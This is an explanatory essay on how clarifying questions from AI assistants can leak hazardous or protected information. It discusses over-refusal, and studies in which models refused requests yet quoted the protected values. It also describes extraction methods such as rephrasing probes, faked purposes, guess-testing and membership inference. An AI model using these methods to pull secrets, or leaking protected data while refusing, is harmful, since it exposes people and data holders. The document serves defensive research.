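# When a Clarifying Question Leaks Hazardous Information or Capability

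## How a clarifying question can give something away

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, asks to learn what a request means, or what it is for, before answering or refusing. Users often leave out details the assistant needs. For example, "Who was the president?" doesn't specify the year, and "How do I open this lock?" doesn't specify whose lock it is. Asking a question can get the missing detail, but the user may also learn something from the question. A leak is any gain in hazardous or protected knowledge that a user draws from an assistant's reply, including a clarifying question.

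### Why assistants ask

Asking a clarifying question is routine between people and takes little effort. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes it as an ordinary way to repair a misunderstanding, and cites earlier findings that language models do it less often than people and tend to pick one reading and answer that. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one plausible reading. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the majority of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked for an answer, the models gave one without refusing or asking a question 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Those most inclined to ask did so in at most about 5 per cent of replies.

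Those models are old now, and assistants have begun to ask more questions. Users seem to like this. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people worked through everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an assistant that either answered at once or asked two questions first. The people who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including planted mistakes, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a question helped.

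Safety is a different reason to ask. A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and its wording doesn't make the user's purpose clear. Such requests are common in computer security. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) points out that the same model may polish a scammer's phishing email and draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts agreed on 150 requests, including a middle group of 50 in which the technique is dual-use or the user has left out the target, the setting or the permission to act. Both limited help and refusal are plausible responses to these 50.

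A refusal is a reply that declines the request, with or without reasons or alternatives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, a policy, or the wrongness of the request. Over-refusal means refusing a request that deserved an answer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) connects it with safety mechanisms that make models too cautious about harmless or ambiguously worded requests. Researchers now tend to measure both over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests; *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), for example, scores them as separate categories. A model can do well on either measure by doing badly on the other. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the AI security company Irregular, concludes that any policy on dual-use requests will sometimes help a misuser (a person who seeks a model's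 help to cause harm, openly or not) and sometimes turn away an honest user.

Asking a clarifying question seems to escape the dilemma, because the assistant neither hands anything over nor turns anyone away. Under the "clarify-first" instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the model should answer clearly safe requests, refuse clearly harmful ones, and ask one question when the doubt bears on safety. Anthropic takes a similar view in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Sonnet 5. It counts as an improvement that the model tends to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking what a requested artifact is for before starting work on it.

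A clarifying question can itself reveal information, depending largely on its form. A closed question, such as "Did you mean X or Y?", suggests possible answers, while an open question, such as "What are you working on?", does not.

### The clerk and the locked archive

Suppose a town archive keeps some papers in a locked room. The clerk may admit only people who are settling a family estate, and should not reveal what the room holds. A visitor who isn't settling an estate asks, on a hunch, for "the papers about the old mill". The clerk wants to be helpful and asks, "The red cabinet or the blue one? And are you settling an estate?"

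The visitor has learned three things from the clerk's question without seeing a single page. First, he now knows that the room has a red cabinet and a blue one, and can ask about either by name. This is a naming leak, in which the question lists options the user did not have. Second, he knows that his hunch that papers about the mill exist was right, since the clerk would hardly ask which cabinet he meant if neither held any. This is a confirmation leak, in which treating a guess as worth asking about shows that it is a good guess. Third, he knows which purpose would get him access. This is a coaching leak, in which the question shows which missing detail or stated purpose would get the request answered, and the user can supply it whether or not it is true.

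Rewording the question can fix some of these leaks, but whether it confirms a hunch depends as much on when the clerk asks it as on the wording. "Which papers about the mill do you need?" removes the naming leak because it doesn't mention the cabinets, but it still confirms that there are papers. "What are you working on?" mentions neither the papers nor the mill, but it still confirms the hunch if the clerk asks only visitors whose papers exist and sends the others straight home. To avoid this, the clerk has to ask every visitor before looking in the catalogue.

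The question "What are you working on?" also avoids mentioning the estate. But if the clerk lets in anyone who mentions one, the visitor can come back next week with a better story. To close the coaching leak, the clerk has to base the decision on something a visitor can't supply just by talking, such as a letter from the probate court. The clerk could then post the requirement on the door, because knowing about the letter doesn't help someone who doesn't have one.

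### Evidence for each kind of leak

Naming is the easiest leak to document, because designers of clarifying questions aim for it. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes small models trained to ask for clarification when a query could refer to several things in a set of documents. It argues that naming the right options matters as much as deciding whether to ask. In one example, a user asks whether "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The reply lists Welsh, Breton and Cornish, adds a few words on how each has fared, and asks which one the user means. The user thought there was one such language and now knows of three, along with most of the answer. The method lists two or three options with a short answer for each, gives a bare list of four to eight, and asks an open question when there are more. It chooses the format by the number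 of options and ignores how sensitive they are. This is helpful for Celtic languages, but over a collection of hazardous material the same design would routinely produce naming leaks.

A name alone can help someone who intends harm. Under the scoring guide in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle information-seeking, a reply fails on dual use if it leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer" to the goal. A reply that names specific substances, software flaws or methods precisely enough to narrow the search substantially fails even if it is incomplete. A closed question could therefore fail without answering anything.

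The best measurement of how often questions reveal details the questioner should withhold comes from a study of people, *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?* (Alceste, Jones and Kassin, 2020). It paired students as investigator and suspect in 59 sessions about a staged theft from a briefcase. The investigators had examined the scene, while 31 of the suspects were innocent and knew nothing about the theft. Each investigator wrote roughly nine questions of their own, and on average 58 per cent of these contained at least one of nine key details, as in "How did you find the combination to the briefcase?" In the 45 sessions with usable recordings, investigators gave away an average of 4.16 of the nine details, partly because the study also required them to pick five questions from a prepared list, half of which contained details.

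Innocent suspects rated their own knowledge of the theft at 1.26 out of 10 before the interview and 6.77 after it. They overestimated how much they had learned. Afterwards, they answered about a fifth of the factual questions correctly and included an average of 1.75 of the nine details in the confessions the researchers asked them to give. Investigators who were promised extra money for a convincing confession leaked fewer details than the others, so investigators can leak details without a motive to do so. Investigators also gave similar estimates of how much they had told guilty suspects, who already knew the details, and innocent suspects, who did not. One explanation Alceste and colleagues discuss is that a questioner who presumes guilt treats the details as shared knowledge. An assistant that presumes it is talking to a professional could make the same mistake, though this experiment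 tested only people.

The evidence for confirmation is thinner. Srivatsav, Luke and colleagues (2020), in *How do the questions asked affect suspects' perceptions*, asked 370 people to imagine themselves as the guilty party in a smuggling story, read interview transcripts, and rate how much the interviewer already knew. Asking about a topic was enough to raise the rating for that topic, though the effect was small (d = 0.12). Adding correct details to the question had no clear further effect. Participants only read transcripts, and the questions differed only slightly, so a real interview might produce a different result. Still, the pattern fits the archive. If mentioning a topic is enough to confirm it, removing details from the question will not prevent the confirmation.

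No comparable experiment isolates coaching, but the leak follows from standard advice about when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* recommends a question only when the answer will change the result. One of the clarify-first instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tells the model to ask if missing context could change the safety policy. A user who knows that an assistant works this way can infer from any question that the outcome depends on the reply. This inference is safer when the assistant asks fewer unnecessary questions. The user can also easily change a request's stated intent, as Irregular points out, by opening with a phrase about testing their own system.

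### The diagnostic question

A clarifying question can cause a naming leak even if it offers no candidate answers. Suppose a novice baker has been changing his flour because his loaves come out with a dull, cracked crust. He asks an experienced baker why this happens, and she asks, "How humid is your oven in the first ten minutes?" Her question is open, but he learns from it that humidity affects the crust, that the early minutes matter, and that he could measure the humidity.

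A diagnostic question like this transfers skill, because much of an expert's skill is knowing which variables to check. If the baker then asks about the temperature of the dough and how long it rose, the novice has a short checklist, probably in rough order of importance, that he can use on the next loaf without her. He can also infer that things she didn't ask about, such as the brand of salt, probably matter less.

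Research on search engines suggests the same. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-designed clarifying questions helped users express their own criteria for comparison. The questions in their own experiment went further by offering two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. In one scenario, the question was whether to install a smart lock oneself or have someone else do it. A participant who had never considered this would learn from the question that there was a choice and what the trade-offs were. The experiment studied how people engaged with and relied on the answer, so it does not show whether they could later apply such criteria to another problem.

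It is therefore an inference, though not a bold one, that a troubleshooting question could help a misuser the way the baker's question helped the novice. The gain should be largest for a person who already has the materials but lacks the experience. An assistant can prevent most of this gain by asking what the work is for before asking how it is going.

### Why asking may still be the better choice

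Most clarifying questions leak nothing that matters. In an example from *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (Larooij, 2026), a librarian asks a visitor to a public library, "Are you looking for books on Greeks or Romans?" The question reveals only topics the visitor could have found on the shelves. He hesitates, then remembers a Babylonian king, whom the librarian had not mentioned. Naming options jogged his memory, as a good closed question is meant to do. An open question might have left him stuck, and a rule against closed questions would deny every honest user this kind of help.

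Much dual-use knowledge is openly available, like the library's shelves. Irregular argues that techniques up to roughly undergraduate level add little risk because people can usually find them easily elsewhere. Confirming a guess that someone could check in any textbook gives away nothing. A leak deserves attention when the option it reveals is hard to find or someone has a duty to protect it. In those cases, the gain can be quantified.

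Not asking also carries risks. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, observe that models often commit silently to one reading of a request, which frustrates users and creates safety risks when the reading is wrong. In the archive, this is the clerk who guesses that the visitor is an heir and brings out the whole folder, which reveals far more than the two cabinet colours. Saparina and Lapata propose listing every reading in one reply, with an answer to each. That saves a turn when the request is harmless, but when it is hazardous it would give away more than a closed question does. Refusing avoids the guess but turns away the defender along with the attacker, and a refusal that gives reasons can also coach the attacker. Another option is a partial answer, which OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages by judging the safety of the answer instead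 of sorting requests into answer or refuse. A clarifying question has to be compared with what the assistant would otherwise have done, and it is usually better than a full answer to the wrong person.

### Few direct experiments

Direct experiments on this leak are scarce, partly because of how researchers value questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long tradition of judging a question by how much its answer improves the result. By that measure, the baker's question about humidity scores well if the novice's reply lets her fix the loaf, regardless of what he learned from hearing the question.

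Safety tests have a similar gap. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of harmful help over several turns, uses an automatic grader that counts a reply as compliance if it goes along with the request but asks for clarification. Li and colleagues define non-compliance as a reply that delivers none of the requested output, which seems to include a reply that only asks a question. The same question could therefore count as help in one study and refusal in the other, and neither label records what the user learned from it.

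Larooij comes closest to addressing this problem. He considers an assistant that helps people search a collection containing sensitive files, and notes that an attacker would have to work from the system's questions instead of its answers. His paper is a research proposal and reports no experiment. The remaining evidence comes from related cases, some much more similar than others. Protected records are a close match, because a question about a file can confirm that the file exists. Tests in which the model responds after a user explains a purpose are relevant to coaching. An unrequested offer at the end of a reply can name options just as a closed question does, but it follows an answer instead of preceding one. Explanations of refusals are less similar, since they can coach a misuser without asking a question.

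## Protected records: denials and questions that confirm a secret

Long before AI assistants existed, keepers of private records had to deal with replies that revealed secrets. In the town archive, the clerk confirmed a visitor's hunch by asking which cabinet he meant. Database researchers had the same problem when they tried to let people query private data without exposing anyone's entry, and they found that even denying a query can expose an entry.

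### Denials in database auditing

A hospital might let researchers ask for totals and maximums over its patient records while keeping each patient's value private. It can do this by putting a program called an auditor between the users and the database. The auditor takes queries one at a time and checks whether the new answer, combined with its earlier ones, would reveal any patient's value. If so, it denies the query; otherwise, it gives the true answer. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in their 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing* that the denials can leak the data. Shmatikov explains how in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides about the paper.

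Suppose the database holds one number for each of three people, and a user asks for the largest of the three. The auditor answers 5, which is safe because any of the three might have it. The user then asks for the largest of the first two. If the true answer is 5, the auditor gives it, because the user can't tell which of the two has the 5. If the true answer is below 5, the auditor denies the query, because the user could work out from the answer that the third person has the 5. But the user can follow the same reasoning, so the denial also reveals that the third person has the 5.

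In an example Shmatikov takes from Nissim, a denial reveals everything the answer would have. A user learns that three people's values add up to 15, asks for the largest, and is denied. The answer would have exposed someone's value only if all three were equal, since otherwise the user couldn't tell whose was the largest. The user can therefore conclude that each value is 5.

A denial can also leak information later, when the user combines it with an answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from learning a value to within about one unit. The user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor denies the query. The user can infer that both values are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values and gets the answer 50. That rules out a second value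 near 100, so the first two values are near 0 and the third is just under 50. The user now knows all three values approximately, although the auditor answered only one query. The auditor should have denied the second query too, but it kept track only of its past answers and not its denials. An assistant that checks for leaks using only its past answers, and not its past questions and refusals, would make the same mistake.

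The remedy is to decide whether to deny a query using only what the user already knows. An auditor is simulatable if a program could make the same decisions from the past queries, the past answers and the new query, without seeing the database. The user has the same information and could run that program, so the decision reveals nothing new. In the first example, a simulatable auditor would look for any set of values that fits the earlier answer and that the new answer would expose. The values 1, 2 and 5, in that order, are such a set, so it denies the query even when the actual values are 5, 2 and 1 and answering would do no harm.

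This protection also blocks some safe answers, and sometimes nearly all of them. Suppose each person's value is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and a user asks how many of two people are a yes. An answer of 2 would expose both. At the start, any such question could have that answer, so an auditor that never looked at the data would have to deny them all. Shmatikov notes that the auditor therefore seems to need the actual values, but considering them makes its denials informative. His slides also list alternatives to auditing, including adding random noise to the data or the answers.

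### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Government agencies face the same problem when someone requests records whose existence is secret. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release any requested record unless an exemption applies. An agency ordinarily searches for the record, removes what it may withhold, and cites the exemption. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that helps resolve disputes over these requests, points out that this process confirms that the record exists. When the record's existence is itself protected, the agency may reply that it can neither confirm nor deny having such records.

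Lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response, after the ship Glomar Explorer. *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* (Langbart, 2024) recounts that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the ship in the early 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down. The attempt only partly succeeded. The story reached the press in 1975, followed by reports that the CIA had tried to persuade news organisations not to publish it. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, requested the CIA's records of those contacts, and the agency refused to say whether it had any.

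She sued, and in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wright (1976) compared her position to that of someone asking for a document that says either "Yes, we have records" or "No". On this view, the yes or no is itself information, and the agency has to justify withholding it. The appeals court reversed the lower court's ruling for the agency and sent the case back. The CIA would have to explain its position publicly, in as much detail as possible, before the lower court considered any secret evidence. Wright mentions that the government's own disclosures in a Los Angeles tax case had already forced it to stop refusing to confirm any involvement with the ship.

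A fact can still need protection after it has been in the newspapers. OGIS explains that a leak or a press report is not an official acknowledgment, whereas a CIA statement that it held the records would have been one. An official "yes" gives someone who has read several conflicting stories about a ship confirmation that no newspaper could supply. An assistant can provide similar confirmation to a user who has collected rumours and wants to know which one is right.

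The reply works only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), guidance for agencies on requests about named people, describes an agency that receives ten requests for investigation files, each about a different person. It has no file on the first nine people and says so, but it has a file on the tenth and refuses to confirm or deny it. Anyone who compares the replies can tell which person the agency investigated. The agency has made the same mistake as the auditor that denied a query only when the third value was 5. The guidance therefore tells agencies to use the reply consistently, "regardless of whether responsive records do actually exist".

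The simplest way to be consistent is to decide from the request alone. OGIS says that agencies ordinarily do not search for records before refusing to confirm or deny that they exist. The CIA's website lists ten subjects that will get this reply, including covert relationships and budget data. A requester who reads the list can predict the reply, much as a user can predict a simulatable auditor's decisions.

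The 1986 guidance, though, required agencies to search first when a request named a person. The file might show that the person had died or that the government had already acknowledged the investigation, or it might contain something of strong public interest. Searching need not leak anything if the reply is the same whether or not a file exists. But an exception that depends on the file's contents leaks a little, because anyone who gets the standard reply can infer that the agency found nothing it felt obliged to release.

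The law on searching first is still in dispute. In a filing to the US Supreme Court, the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability (2025) asked for more time to petition on whether the Act allows Glomar responses at all and, if so, whether agencies must search before giving one. An agency that doesn't search can't reveal what it would have found, but it also can't release the parts that needed no protection.

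The 1986 guidance also covers questions to the requester. Before searching, an agency may ask, for example, whether the person named in the request has died or has agreed to the release. Because the agency hasn't looked for a file yet, the question can't depend on what is in it. The evidence OGIS describes for these points, death certificates and privacy waivers, is also hard to fake. And requesters gain little by inventing a sympathetic reason, because their identity and personal need don't count towards the public interest in a record.

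It is riskier for an agency to write and ask whether the requester will pay the search fees, because a hopeful requester could easily read that as a sign that there is something to find. The guidance says that such a letter should explain that the agency may never be able to acknowledge any records. This warning makes the question weaker evidence that a file exists.

### An assistant that reads the files before it asks

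Officials who handle information requests often contact requesters to narrow broad requests. Larooij considers giving this job to his proposed search assistant, which would search the collection using the vague request, then use the results to write a clarifying question. This should produce better questions on specialised subjects that a language model has little information about, but it also makes the question depend on documents the user may not see.

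Suppose the town archive installs such an assistant, and a visitor types "the old mill". If the archive holds nothing on the mill, the assistant might ask, "Which mill do you mean?" If the locked room holds a file on an insurance dispute, the assistant might ask, "Are you interested in the sale of the mill or the insurance claim?" A visitor who had only suspected a claim now has good reason to believe there was one.

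Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in a collection. Larooij describes several existing methods for use against systems that answer questions from private documents. An attacker can ask directly whether the system has the document, blank out words in a passage and see whether the system can fill them in, or ask something so specific that only the target document could supply the answer. These methods don't carry over directly to clarifying questions, where the attacker has only indirect signals, "based on what the system asks rather than what it answers". One obvious approach would be to send the same vague request in several wordings and note which topics keep coming up in the questions.

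Larooij's first step is to define the attack by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can do, how the assistant works, and what counts as sensitive. The sensitive material could be a passage, a whole document or an entire collection, and this last choice affects which questions are safe. If the only secret is one name in an otherwise public report, the assistant can mention the report. If the whole collection is secret, any question that shows familiarity with its subject may be a leak.

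Larooij notes that existing defences for systems that answer from documents mostly look for unusual queries or tell the model in its instructions what to protect. He expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other under this approach, and proposes instead changing what the search passes to the model.

One of his proposals is to replace documents with more general descriptions, such as topics or labels, so that each document looks the same as at least *k* others. If *k* is 4, the insurance file might share the label "property disputes, 1920s" with four other files. The assistant could then ask about property disputes, and an observer with no other clues would have a one in five chance of guessing which file prompted the question. This hides only which file the assistant found. If all five files concern disputes over the mill, the observer still learns that the mill was in dispute.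 Each group therefore has to include documents that differ in whatever the archive wants to hide.

Larooij also proposes adding noise to the search results, so that the assistant would sometimes ask about a topic the collection has no files on and sometimes leave out a topic it does have a file on. He takes the idea from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what an output reveals about any one record. A procedure meets the standard if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means stronger protection.

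Suppose the visitor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the insurance file exists. If ε is 0.1, one question can raise his estimate to at most about 11 per cent. The limit is about 23 per cent if ε is 1, and about 69 per cent if ε is 3. The budgets add up across questions, so ten questions at 0.1 each can reveal as much as one question at 1. An assistant that lets a visitor keep rephrasing his request therefore needs a single budget that covers all his attempts. Larooij says only that differential privacy inspired his approach, so it is unclear whether his noise would meet the standard.

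He argues that noise may be acceptable in a clarifying question because the question does not have to state facts. This seems right for the mill, where an irrelevant option wastes a few seconds of the visitor's time. It is less convincing for investigation files. An assistant that asked at random whether someone meant "the fraud inquiry" would cast suspicion on people nobody had investigated, so noise is best suited to secrets where a false hint harms no one.

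Larooij would test the defences at several privacy budgets, measuring how often attacks succeed and how well the assistant still does its job. He would score clarifying questions by how well the search that follows finds the right documents. He suggests using two existing collections, Avocado and SARA, whose documents are labelled for both sensitivity and relevance. The paper is a proposal, so it gives no figures for how often an assistant's questions would expose a file or how much the defences would reduce the assistant's usefulness.

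### Refusals that quote the secret

The evidence is better for cases where a model has already read the secret and only its instructions stop it from repeating it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested this with certificates of origin, trade documents that state where goods come from. A certificate includes public facts such as the country of origin, commercial figures such as weight, and the identities of the exporter, producer and recipient. In the test, a data-sharing agreement protected the identities.

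The researchers' software fetched a certificate and put it into the model's prompt, including the protected details and a statement of the duty to protect them. The study ran nine model configurations five times on each of 20 adversarial tasks. Four used Claude models, three used versions of GPT-5.6, one used GPT-6 Astra, and one used a small open-weight Qwen model. The researchers left out one task for one model because a different model had answered it, leaving 895 trials.

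The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of these trials, or about 6 per cent. The model complied with the request in 25 of the 52 and refused in the other 27, but quoted the protected value in each refusal. Such a refusal might read, "I'm not able to share that the buyer is Harbour Toys." A grader that checked only whether the model declined would count all 27 as successes.

The 6 per cent is not a good estimate for any particular model, because the leaks were concentrated in a few configurations and three never leaked. The share of leaks that came from refusals may be more stable. In an earlier run, 24 of 39 leaks were refusals, though Lee and Lee later repeated the trials because some of the models had received stray background information. They did not examine clarifying questions separately in either run. It is a small inference that a model that can name the buyer while refusing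 could also name the buyer in a question, such as "Do you mean the shipment to Harbour Toys?"

Lee and Lee prefer to keep the secret away from the model. They placed a program between the database and the model to remove the protected fields from each certificate. In a separate set of adversarial trials, the models leaked protected values in 56 of 219 trials when they had only instructions to follow, and in none of 219 when the program removed the fields. The small Qwen model accounted for 47 of the 56 leaks. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks under both arrangements, so removing the fields did not measurably reduce their performance on these tasks.

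The program works only if it is given the secret's location. Lee and Lee also tried 16 harder cases, including some where the protected value was in free text or a scanned attachment, or could be worked out from permitted fields. An automatic check could score seven of these, and the program let the value through in all seven. Government files contain a lot of free text, so an archive could not rely on this method alone.

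Another option is to check the reply after the model has written it. Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023), in *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, built a filter with its own store of secrets. The filter answered each question from that store and blocked the main system's answer if the two answers were too similar. It reduced the leakage score from 0.43 to about 0.25, while accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.65, partly because some of the correct answers were secret. The systems were small and are now out of date, so the numbers matter less than the design. Because the filter blocks answers that resemble a secret, a user who notices a block can infer that the question came close to one, just as the database user could learn from a denial. Rollings and colleagues wanted the filtering to be invisible to users, which would prevent this inference but could leave an honest user thinking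 that an incomplete answer was complete.

### Asking without looking

These works suggest, though none states it, that whether an assistant asks a clarifying question, and what it asks, should not depend on the secret. The assistant should decide using only the request, the conversation so far and its published policy, all of which the user can already see. Each possible question is then as likely if the protected record exists as if it doesn't, so a user who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of an insurance file still thinks so after the question. The number and timing of questions matter too. An assistant that asks one question when there is no record and three when there is one reveals whether the record exists, even if each question is harmless.

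An assistant can follow the rule and still ask specific questions. OGIS describes how intelligence agencies keep classified and unclassified records in separate systems and sometimes split a reply, saying what they found in the unclassified files and neither confirming nor denying anything about the classified ones. An assistant could likewise base its questions only on the open catalogue, without searching the locked room. If public files cover both the sale of the mill and its restoration, it could ask which one interests the visitor. The disadvantage is that an heir entitled to see the insurance file gets no hint that it exists and has to ask for it by name.

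Following the rule prevents a question from confirming a hunch about the records, but it does not prevent coaching. Preventing coaching still requires demanding evidence, such as a waiver or a death certificate.

The rule is much harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, which is general and not held in a record. The clerk can ask a question before opening the catalogue, but a language model learned what it knows during training and can't wait to look it up until after it has asked. Its knowledge also makes its questions useful. If the experienced baker's questions could not depend on what she knows about baking, she could still ask, "What are you making?", but not how humid the oven was.

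An assistant also has more trouble than a database auditor telling what the user already knows. The auditor has a complete list of the answers it has given, and a simulatable auditor makes its decisions from that list. An assistant doesn't know what someone has read in a textbook, heard from a colleague or learned from another assistant. The same question about humidity gives a novice baker something new to try but adds nothing to what a professional knows, and the assistant can't reliably tell from the conversation alone which one it is talking to.

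Giving everyone the same reply would also be far more disruptive for an assistant than for an agency. A Glomar response covers a fairly narrow kind of request, such as one for investigation files on a named person, and an agency can usually recognise it from the wording. Hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary chemistry, biology and computing, so an assistant that gave the same blank reply to every question that might touch on it would turn away many students and professionals. The auditor had the same problem when it had to deny every question about yes-or-no values because one possible answer was revealing.

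The rule still works when a user is testing guesses. Suppose a shopkeeper sells wooden puzzle boxes and has promised not to reveal how they open. A customer suggests pressing the lid, then turning the box upside down, and each time the shopkeeper says it won't work. When the customer suggests sliding the left panel, the shopkeeper says he can't discuss the solution, so the customer now knows to slide the left panel. The change in response gives away the secret, as it did with the Justice Department's tenth request, although no records are involved here. Asking why the customer wanted to know would also have confirmed the guess.

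An assistant could give away hazardous knowledge in the same way by correcting a user's wrong guesses and becoming cautious only at the right one. The correct method may already be on a public forum among a dozen wrong ones, and the change in tone would identify it. To avoid this, the assistant should treat the first guess as if it were correct. If it would refuse to confirm the right answer, it should also decline to rule out wrong ones. If it needs to ask what the user is working on, it should ask before judging any guess. It does not have to pretend not to know the answer, because it can recognise from the message alone that the user wants a guess checked on a restricted subject.

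## Measuring what a permitted reply reveals

Checking the shopkeeper's replies for the solution to the puzzle box would have found nothing wrong, even though the customer worked out from them which panel to slide. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing how strongly the user believes the right answer before and after the exchange. This measure can also be applied to replies that don't answer the question.

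### The formula

They call the measure impermissible information leakage, because it counts only movement towards an answer the assistant should not help the user reach. Let p be the user's belief in the correct answer before the exchange, as a probability between 0 and 1, and let p′ be the belief afterwards. The leak is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

The ratio p′/p is how many times more likely the right answer now seems. If the belief hasn't changed, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the leak is 0. The logarithm makes each doubling of belief count the same, whatever the starting point.

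The logarithm alone would be a poor measure of danger, so the formula multiplies it by the final belief. Glukhov and colleagues compare a user whose belief goes from 0.1 to 0.9 with one whose belief goes from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs grow ninefold, so the logarithm is about 2.2 for each. But the first user is now confident enough to act, while the second still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief gives scores of about 1.98 and 0.02.

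The weight also means that a reply convincing the user that the right answer is impossible scores 0, the same as a reply that teaches nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept this because a misuser who is sure of a wrong answer doesn't worry the provider. However, the measure doesn't count the harm to an honest user who ends up equally sure of it.

### Scoring a clarifying question

Glukhov and colleagues scored answers, so applying the formula to clarifying questions is an inference from their work and not one of their results. Suppose the customer knows that the first move is one of four: sliding the left panel, pressing the lid, turning the box over or twisting a corner. He thinks all four equally likely, so p is 0.25. The right move is the left panel. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

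| What the shopkeeper says | Belief in the left panel afterwards | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| An open question, such as "What have you tried?" | 0.25 | 0 |
| A closed question naming two moves picked at random | 0.25 | 0 |
| A closed question naming three moves, chosen to include the right one | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| A closed question naming two moves, chosen to include the right one | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A reply that makes the customer 90 per cent sure | 0.90 | 1.15 |
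| The solution | 1.00 | 1.39 |

In the table, the closed question "Are you trying the left panel or the lid?" leaks 0.35 if the shopkeeper chose the pair because it included the right move, and nothing if he chose the pair at random. The wording is the same in both cases, so nobody could score the question just by reading it. The same was true of the archive, where a question was safe if the clerk asked it without looking in the catalogue.

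The scores assume that the customer knows how the shopkeeper chooses. If he wrongly believes that a random pair must contain the right move, he will still be correct half the time, and his belief in the left panel will then rise to 0.5. The formula records this luck as a leak of 0.35.

### One reply or all of them

Most safety tests label each reply as allowed or forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call a person who tries to get a forbidden reply a security adversary, and an assistant defeats this person by never giving one. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer and will accept any way of getting it, so the test should measure what this person can work out from all the replies together. The researchers found in experiments that individually permitted replies can together reveal knowledge the assistant is supposed to withhold.

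Clarifying questions can also leak more together than the sum of what they leak separately. Suppose the shopkeeper asks about the left panel or the lid on Monday, and about the left panel or the corner on Tuesday, choosing both pairs to include the right move. Either question would leak 0.35 on its own. But only the left panel is in both pairs, so the customer now knows it is the right move. The total leak is 1.39, twice the sum of the separate scores. If the shopkeeper had repeated Monday's pair on Tuesday, the customer would have learned nothing more from the second question. An assistant that has to ask a closed question on a sensitive subject should therefore offer the same options every time.

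Even a reviewer who reads every reply can miss a leak. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight models to keep a number secret, then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. But a program trained on each model's response patterns could reconstruct every two-digit secret from the seemingly harmless replies of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit secrets.

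The proposed explanation is that the models avoid the value they are protecting. Longer confidentiality instructions made the leak worse. The program got 64 per cent of the digits right when Claude Opus 4.6 had a detailed policy and 5 per cent when it had a single terse line. Guessing would get 10 per cent. These are best cases for the program, which had to know the secret's length and practise on the same model. In another test, the secrets were facts about a user, such as a health condition. A trained program inferred them from routine replies far better than a judge that only read the text for disclosures. Fairoze and colleagues did not test clarifying questions, but a closed question that leaves out an obvious option could give that option away in the same way.

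### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose that a safe assistant should keep the expected leak, averaged over the replies it might give, below a chosen limit, ε. The limit must hold for any set of requests up to a fixed number, k, and for any starting beliefs the provider thinks a misuser might have.

Checking every possible set of requests is impractical, but a proven rule limits the total leak using the limits on single replies. If each reply has an expected leak of at most ε, then k replies leak at most k times ε, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. If the replies are independent once the right answer is fixed, that term is zero and the limits add up, as privacy budgets do. The rule assumes that the assistant doesn't adjust its replies to earlier ones, because a user can always open a new conversation.

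Monday's and Tuesday's questions together leaked twice the sum of their separate leaks without breaking this rule, because the proof averages over everything the customer thought possible beforehand, including the cases where the right move is something else. To him, there was an even chance that Monday's pair would leave out the left panel. On this average, one such question leaks about 0.17 and two leak about 0.29, which is within the limit of 0.35. An assistant can therefore stay within the limit on average and still leak much more in a particular case, which matters if one case is enough to do harm.

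To show that the limit can be met, Glukhov and colleagues describe an assistant that gives its normal reply with probability t and otherwise sends something uninformative, such as a blank. They set t to ε/L, where L is the largest expected leak any single reply could cause, or to 1 if L is already below ε.

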